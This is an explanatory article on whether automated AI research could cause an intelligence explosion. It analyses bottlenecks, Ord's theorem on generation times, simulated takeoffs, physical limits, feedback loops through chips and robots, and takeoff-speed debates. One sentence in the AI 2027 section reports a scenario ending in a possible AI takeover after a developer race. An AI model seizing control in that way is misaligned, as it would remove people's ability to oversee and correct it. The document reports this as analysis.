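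Suppose a research project takes 100 days, ten of which are spent on tasks that only people can do. If AI does everything else a hundred times faster, the other 90 days shrink to less than one, and the project takes about 11 days. Even if AI does everything else instantly, the project still takes ten days, so it cannot become more than ten times faster unless people work faster or their part can be skipped.

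The ceiling is higher if other work can partly replace the missing human work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula for this ceiling that uses the elasticity of substitution between research tasks instead of between labour and compute. If no task can substitute for another (an elasticity of zero), a human share of a tenth gives a ceiling of ten. At the paper's central elasticity of 0.61, the same share gives a ceiling of about 370.

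In either case, the ceiling rises as the human share of the work falls. If people do 5% of the work instead of 10%, the strict limit rises from 10 to 20, and at 1% it is 100. The paper estimates that each time AI's time horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work. One doubling would reduce a human share of 10% to about 4%, and five would reduce it to about 0.1%, which raises the strict limit above 900. People would always do some of the work, but progress could keep accelerating if their share shrank fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

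According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the human share has recently been shrinking about 3.5 times as fast as an intelligence explosion requires. The 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 8.2, and values below 1 would be too slow. AI labour must also get cheaper as automation proceeds, because a fixed number of chips must cover every task that AI takes over. The central estimate for this second condition is only 1.07 times what is needed. Both conditions held in 49% of the paper's simulations, and cheaper AI labour was the tighter constraint in 80% of them. The 49% depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and the model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so the figure is not the probability of an explosion.

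The 60% figure is also less reliable than it seems, because it comes from 96 tasks in METR's collection and assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none longer. Some tasks may need a human regardless of their length. For instance, if a law or company policy required a person to approve each major training run, a longer time horizon would not remove that step.

Some evidence suggests that people still contribute something that more AI labour cannot replace. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR, published in July 2026, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to human labour declined much more slowly, and each 1% gain in speed was estimated to cost about $2,500. The agents'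 results come from a single run, so they are only suggestive, and newer agents may get further before their progress levels off.

### Waiting for experiments and training runs

Some parts of research take time however many researchers and chips a company has. A three-month training run is a long chain of calculations, each depending on the result of the one before. A company can start several runs at once, but if it needs the result of one to design the next, it can finish only four a year.

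Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could get around this waiting time by repeatedly improving an existing model through further training instead of starting again, or by using more efficient methods that need less training. Eth and Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so AI researchers could keep making them shorter. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much shorter they could become. A company might also use its efficiency gains to train more capable models rather than to shorten runs, in which case the waiting time would not fall.

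Philip Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the usual growth models overlook a more general problem. In those models, each additional researcher may contribute less than the last, but enough researchers can achieve any speed of progress. Trammell asks the reader to imagine a team trying to make a robot factory more productive. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, they will not have doubled the factory's productivity ten minutes later, because they have to identify improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over.

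He uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever lets researchers divide up work, do it at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would be one example, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents is another. At any time, this technology limits how many researchers a project can usefully employ. If it improves as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard forecast of an explosion is unaffected. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than the technology being researched, the explosion comes later. If it improves more slowly still, automation may make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

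Trammell shows that no company could have enough chips to avoid the problem by running every possible experiment at once. Even if each of a model's ten trillion adjustable numbers could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models, far too many to store, let alone test. Researchers have to choose which experiments to run, and they choose better once they have seen earlier results.

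AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy can start with everything the others know, and copies can exchange code and experiment logs directly. Trammell expects this to greatly increase how many researchers can work together, but a one-time increase still leaves a limit. Copies of today's models also share biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, although he expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

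Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. His argument mainly weakens forecasts of when that will happen, because hardly anyone has studied how quickly parallelization technology improves. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making NanoGPT train more efficiently, for a fixed period. The results would show how many agents can work on a problem before additional ones mostly repeat the others' work, and whether better coordination tools change that number.

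### Experiments that would settle the compute question

The most direct test would be for an AI company to give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but note that it would be expensive. Varying the number of AI agents instead of people would cost less. The cheapest option is to survey managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

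The survey would probably do little to determine σ. In the production function above, doubling only the number of researchers makes progress 46% faster if σ is 2 and 38% faster if σ is 0.71, a difference no manager could reliably detect. With a thousand times as many researchers, progress is 266 times as fast if σ is 2 and about 5 times as fast if σ is 0.71. A useful experiment therefore has to change the ratio of labour to compute by a very large factor, which was impractical with human staff but is feasible with agents.

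Researchers also need to know whether methods discovered with little compute still help in large models. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers, comparing how much each group discovers, and then testing how well the discoveries carry over from small training runs to large ones. They also suggest controlled experiments to separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. If researchers with small budgets found nearly as many improvements as those with large ones, and those improvements still worked at full scale, compute would be much less of a bottleneck than sceptics expect. But testing at full scale takes a training run as large as those used for the best current models, and very few organisations can afford one.

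## How fast an explosion could go, and where it would stop

Suppose that shortages of compute, data and time do not stop the loop, and AI progress keeps getting faster. Many equations that describe such a process reach infinity within a few years. Whether anything like that could happen depends mostly on how quickly each AI system can produce its successor.

### Three kinds of fast growth

A quantity grows exponentially if its percentage growth rate is constant, and super-exponentially if that rate keeps rising. Super-exponential growth is singular if the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. The table gives an example of each, where A is the level of AI capability and k is a constant that sets the speed and differs from row to row.

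| Growth | Equation | A after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dA/dt = kA | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
| Super-exponential, not singular | dA/dt = kA log A | 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 |
| Singular | dA/dt = kA² | 1, 1.3, 2, 4, infinite |

In the second row, each value is the square of the one before, but A is finite on every date. In the third row, A is still the smallest of the three after three years, then grows past every finite value during the fourth. Singular growth can therefore look slow until shortly before A becomes infinite.

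To find out whether an equation leads to infinity, Ord adds up the time that A needs for each small step upwards. If dA/dt = f(A), a step of size dA takes dA/f(A), so the whole climb takes

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity.

Growth is singular if this total is finite and f(A) stays above zero all the way. The total is finite when f(A) is A raised to any power above 1. Chan and colleagues' equation contains a power of A, so in their model progress that keeps accelerating always becomes infinite. The total is infinite when f(A) is A log A. Ord suggests that progress might be proportional to A log A if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes a little more when there are more colleagues to learn from.

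This case is narrow, because a small change in the returns to research would push growth out of it. But according to Ord, Kurzweil preferred this equation in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, because he found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

### Two early models that reach infinity

The series of ever shorter doublings in the first section (2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years) goes back to a model in Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Solomonoff considered what would happen if AI systems joined the computer scientists whose work makes computing cheaper. At the time, the cost of computing halved about every four years. He reasoned that if AI doubled the size of the research community, the cost would halve every two years. The same money would then buy more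 AI systems to do research, which would lower the cost further.

He wrote this as two equations:

dc/dt = R x and d(ln x)/dt = a c

Here c is the size of the research community, including AI; x is the computing power that a dollar buys; R is the rate of spending on AI researchers; and a is a constant. Both c and x start at 1. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the human research community has. Solomonoff calculated that c would become infinite after 4.6 years if R is 1, after 11.1 years if it is 0.1, and after 21.5 years if it is 0.01.

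He did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations stop being valid before that point. He forecast instead that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years.

The four-year series comes from Ord's simpler version of the model, in which AI does all the work of improving computers.

Moravec later showed that infinitely many generations of machines could fit into a finite time even if speeds grew more slowly than exponentially. Suppose the first generation takes two years to design its successor, and the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first. All the generations together then take 2 × (1 + ¼ + 1/9 + …) years, which is about 3.3. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total is 2 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + …) years, which grows without limit, so infinitely many generations would not fit into any finite time.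 A thousand would take about 15 years and a million about 29.

### Ord's theorem

Solomonoff and Moravec used differential equations, in which every tiny improvement feeds back immediately, but real feedback takes time. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume rises in steps of that length. People hardly notice such short steps, but in AI development a step can last months or years.

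Ord therefore describes improvement as a series of rounds. The generation time, Tₙ, is how long the nth round takes, from one AI system to the improved successor that takes over its work. Aₙ is capability after n rounds, and ΔAₙ is the gain from one round to the next. His theorem gives two conditions for singular growth:

A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite.

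Infinitely many rounds must fit into a finite time, which Ord calls the Zeno condition, after the philosopher whose paradoxes have the same feature. The gains must also add up to more than any fixed amount, which Ord calls the boundlessness condition.

If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains add up to a finite number, A never rises above a certain level, however many generations there are. But if the times add up to a finite number and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many generations finish by a certain date, and together they take A past every finite level.

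Even very large gains per round don't make growth singular if the rounds don't shorten fast enough. In one of Ord's examples, A is multiplied by 2^A in every round, while the generation time shrinks as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. Growth is not singular, because those times add up to infinity. Growth is singular in another example, where the gains shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, but the generation time falls slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01.

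If every round takes at least some minimum time, even a second, the first condition fails, and singular growth is impossible no matter how much each round achieves.

### What the theorem does to the 17-month calculation

In Chan and colleagues' example from the section on acceleration, AI progress becomes ten times faster in 17 months. The ninth and last doubling of software quality in that period takes about half a month. If the pattern continued without limit, infinitely many doublings would occur within about 19 months of the start.

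Training runs can take three months or more. From the third doubling onwards, software would improve faster than a company could train a new model with the improvements. After the 17th month, infinitely many doublings would have to fit into less than two months, which is too short to finish one such run. Software therefore could not reach the infinite point. Chan and colleagues do not expect it to either, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

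The ninth doubling is less of a problem than it seems, because doubling time and generation time are different things:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(gain per generation)

If a three-month generation makes software 64 times as efficient, efficiency doubles six times, or once every half month on average. The doubling time can keep shrinking while the generation time stays at three months, if each generation brings a larger gain than the last. Growth would then be faster than exponential, but it would not become infinite in a finite time.

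Very fast growth is still possible under the theorem, though it may arrive later. If Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β are right, but each improved AI system joins the research only at the end of a three-month round, software would become 512 times as efficient during the tenth round, after 27 to 30 months instead of 17. The thirteenth round alone would improve efficiency about 54-fold, if nothing else had intervened by then.

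In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. His theorem rules out only the infinite case, so it does not establish that claim. Ord also warns that if AI made research ten times faster and the speed stayed the same, each year would still bring a decade of progress, along with many of the dangers.

The theorem also implies that a year of rising growth rates cannot show whether growth is singular, because that depends on every later round. If an important measure of AI rose by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the pattern continued, growth would be super-exponential but would never reach infinity. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would show how much further those times could be shortened.

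### How short a generation could get

Epoch AI found that the time developers spend training the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. The trend would reach that limit around 2027. But companies lengthened their runs to use more compute, so the trend does not show that shorter runs are impossible.

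AI companies could keep retraining from holding back an explosion by using some of their software gains to shorten training runs. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates very roughly that software has to double five times before the pace of software research doubles. For training to keep up, a company also has to halve the length of its runs. It can use a sixth doubling for this, training an equally capable model with half the compute instead of a better model with the same compute. Acceleration then takes only about 20% longer.

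His second calculation gives a much longer delay. It starts when AI takes over all the research. By then, software is already improving about ten times faster than in early 2025, but training runs still last 100 days. In one case, the explosion takes 16 months with retraining and 5 without. If the first run lasts 30 days, retraining roughly doubles the duration instead of tripling it. The delay therefore depends on whether companies shorten their runs before full automation. Progress in these models still goes to infinity, because they let training efficiency improve without limit and treat retraining as a continuous process.

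Other kinds of improvement need no new training run. An AI agent can take just seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same. At the other extreme, developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades.

Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill tried to estimate the fastest conceivable pace in a 2025 paper for Forethought. They suggest that effective compute could perhaps double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. For software, developers can already implement and test some improvements to finished models within a day. For chip production, they draw an analogy to fruit flies, whose population, and therefore total number of brains, can double in about a day under good conditions. The analogy is very loose, as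 they partly admit, because a fruit fly's brain can't run arbitrary software.

According to the same paper, takeoff, the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, is very unlikely to last only minutes, hours or days. Bostrom treated a takeoff that fast as a serious possibility in 2014. Compute is limited and training takes months, so even very aggressive assumptions give a takeoff of several months.

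### Simulated explosions

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden simulate what would happen after full automation. They start at the point where a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. They assume that compute stays fixed from then on and that nobody pauses the work for safety or legal checks.

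Their results depend mainly on three parameters, and they ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges:

| Parameter | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 factors of ten | 11 factors of ten |

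The returns fall as software improves and reach zero at the limit, so no simulated explosion goes on forever. In about 60% of the runs, AI made at least three years of progress, at the average 2020–2024 pace, within one year. In about 20%, it made at least ten years of progress. Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress over a whole year could easily be more than three times as fast as before, and might be more than ten times, but will not be 30 times as fast without a major new paradigm. Thirty years of progress would require software to improve by about 30 orders of magnitude, far more than they think possible.

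Three years of progress separates GPT-2, which could write a few coherent paragraphs, from the first ChatGPT. But the 2020–2024 baseline is out of date, since METR has found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled by October 2026. A threefold speed-up over that baseline is therefore a smaller step from today's pace than it was when the paper appeared.

The estimate for three years of progress in one year depends more on the initial speed-up than on the feedback loop. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of AI progress, so three years of overall progress in one year requires a sixfold speed-up in software. Under their assumptions, the initial speed-up is already above six in about 60% of cases. The loop matters more for extreme bursts. Ten years of progress in four months would require a 60-fold speed-up, well beyond any initial value they allow, yet about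 12% of the simulations reach it.

The initial speed-up is hard to estimate. In one survey, five AI researchers guessed how much faster they would progress with so much extra labour. Their direct answers imply that software would improve ten times faster, but when they estimated the sources of the gain separately, the total came to 28 times. A simple economic model gives a factor of 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median estimate of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will have made the easiest improvements before full automation.

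The value of r involves even more judgement. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, double it to 2.8 because a more capable AI is worth more than an extra copy, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after pretraining. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for methods that work only on larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns will have worsened by the time of full automation. Each step is reasonable, but a modest change to any of them could move the result below 1. The model also assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between labour and compute. If compute is harder to replace with labour than this implies, both the initial jump and the later acceleration would be smaller.

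Adding retraining to the simulation hardly changes the results, because training runs get shorter as progress speeds up. If a company could still finish only four runs a year, each new model would need about 5.6 times the effective compute of the last to make three years of progress in one year, which seems feasible. To make ten years of progress in one year, each model would need about 300 times the effective compute of the last. The tenfold scenario therefore depends much more on shorter training runs or on improvements that need no retraining.

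### Measures that can reach infinity harmlessly

A measure of AI performance can become infinite without any AI becoming infinitely capable. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake once in 100 tasks, then once in 10,000, and finally stops making mistakes. The average number of tasks between mistakes goes from 100 to 10,000 to infinity. Over the same period, its reliability rises only from 99% to 99.99% to 100%.

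Ord compares this to a problem in physics. In 1916, Karl Schwarzschild's equations for a black hole contained an infinity at its edge. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from the choice of coordinates, not from the black hole itself.

METR's time horizon has a similar weakness, according to Ord. An infinite horizon would mean that an AI system could do the kind of tasks METR tests, however long, with perfect reliability. Such a system might still learn slowly, lack creativity or fail at harder problems. Unlimited effective compute would not necessarily make AI good at everything either, since performance might level off on tasks that can't be checked automatically.

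Whether progress counts as super-exponential can depend entirely on the scale used to measure it. Singular growth is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm.

### Possible ceilings

Discussions of an intelligence explosion sometimes assume that it would end in something close to perfect rationality. Ord describes several limits that could stop it sooner:

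- *Intelligence itself.* Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose an unfair game, and could not predict some chaotic systems.
- *Physical resources.* The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and reaching the others would take a very long time.
- *The type of hardware or algorithm.* The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm.
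- *Training data.* An AI system could be very intelligent and still lack skills for which it has no suitable data, especially skills that people cannot easily put into words.
- *The starting point.* The first AI system in the series may have flaws that its successors inherit, and progress may stall before it reaches any of the other limits.

Two explosions could therefore stop at very different levels. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates some of the limits in terms of effective compute: better software could add about 12 factors of ten, better chips about 6, and more chips about 5 if they run on energy captured on Earth. Capturing all of the sun's energy would add another 9.

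The figure for chips has the firmest basis. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At about ten erasures per calculation, a chip could do at most 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ in 2025. That leaves room for 6.5 factors of ten, but Forethought expects the current type of chip to gain only about two. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might exceed the Landauer limit.

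The software estimate is much rougher. It compares AI with the human brain, which does about 10²⁴ calculations over a lifetime of learning. An AI system that needed 10²⁹ to reach the same level would be 100,000 times less efficient, or five factors of ten. Forethought adds about seven more because the brain is probably not an ideal learner either. For example, people spend little of their lives on focused study and don't live long enough to use their brain's full capacity to learn. Davidson and Houlden, who produced this part of the estimate, say it involves much guesswork. They also note that the largest gain in training efficiency Epoch AI has recorded was about two factors of ten, over three years.

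### From acceleration to a plateau

A limit on generation time would affect an explosion earlier than a ceiling on intelligence would. Ord thinks the most plausible course has four phases, which he numbers from zero:

0. People do all the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
1. AI takes over more of the research, and each round gets shorter. The growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
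2. Rounds approach their minimum length. AI keeps improving exponentially, but at a much faster machine pace.
3. AI approaches a ceiling, and its growth slows and levels off.

For example, if each round doubles capability and rounds shorten from a year to a month, growth rises from twofold to 4,096-fold a year and stays at that rate until capability nears the ceiling. Ord describes the slowdown in phase 3 with an equation for limited growth, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. The second term is negligible while A is small and cancels the first when A reaches K, so growth stops.

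Phase 2 is exponential only because Ord assumes that each round multiplies capability by the same factor. If that factor kept growing, growth would stay super-exponential even with rounds of fixed length, and if it shrank, progress would slow well before the ceiling. With a constant or growing factor, capability could rise by many factors of ten after rounds had stopped getting shorter, so AI could still be far from its limits at that point.

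## The order of events, from automated research to the wider economy

An intelligence explosion confined to software would at first change little outside the AI companies. The new systems would run on existing chips and draw power from existing grids. Several more things would have to happen for the acceleration to reach chipmaking, science and the rest of the economy, and any of them could fail even if the software stage succeeded.

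### Five stages

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes an intelligence explosion that leads to a technological explosion and then an industrial one. The table divides the same sequence into five steps.

| Stage | What triggers it | What it produces | What could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research | AI can complete whole research projects unaided | Millions of digital researchers | Missing research judgement, or a ban |
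| Software improves fast | Returns to research effort above 1 | Far more capable AI on the same chips | Too little compute for experiments |
| AI designs better chips | AI that can do the design work of chip companies | More computing per chip | Physical limits, slow construction of chip factories |
| Robots build chips and more robots | Cheap robots that can do most physical work | A machine workforce that grows by itself | Clumsy or expensive robots, energy shortages |
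| Science and industry speed up | AI and robot labour spreads through the economy | Faster invention and growth | Slow experiments, slow adoption, tasks that only people can do |

The stages would overlap. Mathematics needs no laboratory, for instance, so it could speed up long before there were any robots.

80,000 Hours gives rough numbers for the early stages. The number of AI systems that a given set of chips can run has been tripling annually, so if a company starts with 10 million digital workers and makes three years of software progress in one year, it can run about 270 million by the end of that year. If the number of chips then doubles, as it has roughly every year, the company can run 540 million.

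Profit would drive the move from software to chips. A chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a skilled employee could earn $20 an hour or more, so investors would want to build as many as possible. Without robots, this demand would eventually run out, because once a hundred digital experts were checking every small decision, another chip would earn less than it cost.

Robots would extend automation to the rest of the economy. The world's car factories make about 90 million cars a year, and 80,000 Hours estimates that, if converted, they could make between 100 million and one billion human-sized robots a year. It also cites a model by Epoch AI in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 each would make the economy grow by 30% a year. That growth figure assumes that the robots can do what human workers do, which is the main difficulty.

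### Three feedback loops

Three loops could keep AI progress accelerating: AI improves AI software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) estimates the strength of each loop with the ratio r, whose threshold is 1, as in the software case.

For chip technology, the historical value of r is about 5. Figures cited by 80,000 Hours illustrate this ratio. Between 1971 and 2011, investment in semiconductors grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, while the computing power of a chip grew a million-fold, or about 20 doublings. Forethought lowers the value to 3 because human thinking makes up only part of what goes into hardware research. It then doubles it to 6, since better chips also allow more capable AI, and reduces it to 4 because the easiest improvements are gone. Many experts also think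 today's type of chip is close to its physical limits, which is a reason to go lower still.

The argument about chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which already puts r at 1, and any improvement in the robots pushes it higher. Scarce raw materials would pull it down, but in the past, better technology more than made up for scarcity.

| Loop | r | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Chance in combination with the loops above it |
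|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 1.2 | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | about 4, less an allowance for physical limits | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | above 1 | 80% | 90% |

If the three loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough on its own would be 82.5% for the first two and 96.5% for all three. Forethought's combined figures are lower because the same setback could weaken several loops at once. For example, if more compute stopped making AI more intelligent, both chip loops would be weaker. All these odds are rough judgements, and they leave out regulation and any other deliberate slowdown.

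The odds also cover only whether progress would keep speeding up, not how fast it would be. The loop most likely to work is also the slowest to start, because it depends on chip factories that take years to build. If the software loop proved too weak, AI progress could still accelerate through chips and robots, though 80,000 Hours expects this to take five to 20 years instead of months. Evidence against a software explosion is therefore weaker evidence against the singularity hypothesis as a whole.

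### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI capable of research could produce a century of technological progress in a decade or less. 80,000 Hours illustrates this pace by imagining that people had made all the discoveries of the twentieth century between 1900 and 1910, so that quantum physics, penicillin, DNA sequencing and the internet arrived within two or three election cycles.

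The world has about 10 million scientists. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) estimates that Nvidia's AI chips in early 2026 could run about as many digital researchers if AI software were as efficient as the brain. The capacity of those chips has been doubling every ten months. At that rate, it would grow a hundredfold in five and a half years, even if the software did not improve.

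Multiplying the number of researchers by a hundred would speed up progress by a factor of less than a hundred. In the growth equation from the section on acceleration, the speed of progress rises with the number of researchers to the power λ. If λ is 0.5, a hundredfold workforce makes progress ten times faster, so a century of progress at the earlier pace would take a decade. If λ is 0.25, progress is only about three times faster. In both cases, the pace would later fall as ideas got harder to find, unless the workforce kept growing.

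MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario does not require superintelligence or a self-sustaining loop in AI software. Progress would probably be very uneven because the scenario still depends on laboratories, with a century's worth of mathematics arriving well before a century's worth of medicine.

### *AI 2027* and its record so far

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, the best-known dated scenario, in April 2025. Kokotajlo had written an earlier forecast in 2021. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes that forecast as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following years, though Alexander is not a neutral judge of his co-author's work. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the forecast appeared. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write a sequel.

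In *AI 2027*, the leading company has an AI system that programs better than its best engineers by March 2027. That system speeds up AI research, AI surpasses the best human researchers by September, and superintelligence exists by about the end of the year. Robots are mass-produced only afterwards. According to *AI 2027 vs. Reality* (2026), the scenario has two endings. In one, a race between developers leads to a possible AI takeover, while in the other they slow down and keep more control. Kokotajlo gave a roughly 50% chance that even the superhuman AI programmer would not exist by the end of 2027, so its absence then would not show that his overall forecast was badly wrong.

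In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reported that the measurable quantities in the group's own scenario had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. Later in the year, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90%. The superhuman programmer was due 23 months after the scenario's publication. At 90% of the predicted pace, it would arrive around June 2027, and at 65%, around March 2028. These dates are rough because they assume that progress continues at the same fraction of the predicted pace.

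An overall score also combines measures of unequal importance. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, points out that the 65% figure mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. Revenue at the leading companies had reached 80% of the level the scenario predicted, but AI's boost to AI research had reached only 17%. That boost links automated research to fast software progress, so a shortfall there damages the scenario much more than a delay in building data centres. The gap may have narrowed since, given the speed-up that METR later measured at Anthropic.

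The updated model also takes into account that a company has to train a new AI system before it can benefit from most software improvements, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasts assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so a voluntary pause or a legal limit would push every forecast date back.

### A sudden jump or a continuous rise

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length on a blog how an AI takeoff would unfold. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might find a few crucial insights, improve its AI from below the human level to far above it within weeks or even hours, and leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson replied that progress usually comes from many small improvements by people and firms that trade with and copy one another, so a single project was unlikely to outpace everyone else combined. He still thought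 that machine intelligence could greatly speed up economic growth, as farming and the Industrial Revolution had, with output doubling in weeks or months.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano turned the continuous view into a testable prediction that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown for long. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI system that can transform the world, someone will build a slightly worse one, and companies will already be making a lot of money from it.

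Yudkowsky's main counterexample was human evolution. Human brains are only a few times larger than those of chimpanzees and have much the same structure, yet only humans have been to the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to invent things, so a small change could produce a large gain in that ability. AI developers look for useful abilities at every step, so they are less likely to miss such a large gain.

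The history of AI since then fits Christiano and Hanson better in one respect. Several companies have improved their models release by release and sold the weaker versions, and none has left its rivals far behind. But economic output has not yet begun to surge, and Christiano's prediction could still fail. In *AI 2027*, AI improves continuously, but superintelligence arrives before the economy has had four years to double. People inside an AI company would see fast, continuous progress, while an economist watching national output would see almost no change and then a jump. Part of the old dispute is therefore about whether to track AI capabilities or economic output.

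Trammell and Korinek also argue that if the explosion starts in AI research, ordinary economic statistics will give very little warning, so normal statistics cannot rule it out. Outsiders could still test the hypothesis by measuring the pace of research inside AI companies, which would rise first. METR has shown that they can measure it, at least when a company gives them access.

According to 80,000 Hours, those who have thought most about the question now fall into two main camps. One expects steady progress, then an intelligence explosion lasting three to 12 months, with chips and robots following later. The other expects chips and robots to contribute most of the acceleration, with all the stages speeding up gradually over five to 20 years. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists tend to favour the faster version, and economists the slower one.

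James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued in *Science* in 2026 that the next intelligence explosion will come from large numbers of AI agents and people working together, much as a city does, rather than from the single enormous mind of the traditional picture. Genewein and colleagues also list large groups of agents as one of four possible paths to superintelligence, and think that a series of major changes may describe the future better than one big step.

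If Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas are right, the rules by which agents cooperate could matter as much as each agent's intelligence. That would bring the scenario closer to Hanson's. But a company that runs a million copies of one model also has a society of agents, and it could keep all of them working on its own research. Having many agents involved would not by itself make an intelligence explosion slow or spread its benefits widely.

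### A growth model that combines the loops

Economists can add the loops together in a model of the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek give a simplified version in which machines do all the research:

Y ∝ A × K^α

growth rate of A ∝ K^λ / A^β

Y is output, A is the level of technology, and K is capital, which includes machines, chips and AI systems. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, and λ and β have the same meaning as before. If people reinvest a fixed fraction of output, K grows in proportion to Y. Substituting one equation into the other shows that growth keeps speeding up if

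λ / (1 − α) > β.

The term 1/(1 − α) comes from the economic loop, in which better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more machines to do research. At present α is about a third, so this loop makes the research loop 1.5 times as strong. That may not be enough, because Bloom and colleagues' estimate of λ/β for the whole economy is about a third, and 1.5 times a third is only half the threshold. But if machines also did half of the production work that people do now, α would rise to two thirds and 1/(1 − α) to 3, which would be enough to reach the threshold.

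*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed model of this kind. It has separate research sectors for software, hardware and other technology, and progress in one sector helps the others. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and output becomes infinite within six years.

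*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by the same economists, reports that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for singular growth, and 8% would be enough to double the economy's long-run growth. Hardware research matters most because its returns have diminished so slowly. Automating a task there contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in producing ordinary goods.

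These results depend heavily on the assumption that no task is a bottleneck. The model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1, so a shortage of human work never limits output. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they believe bottlenecks are important in reality. They also show that growth can still become explosive with bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, but whether it would do so is an empirical question outside the model.

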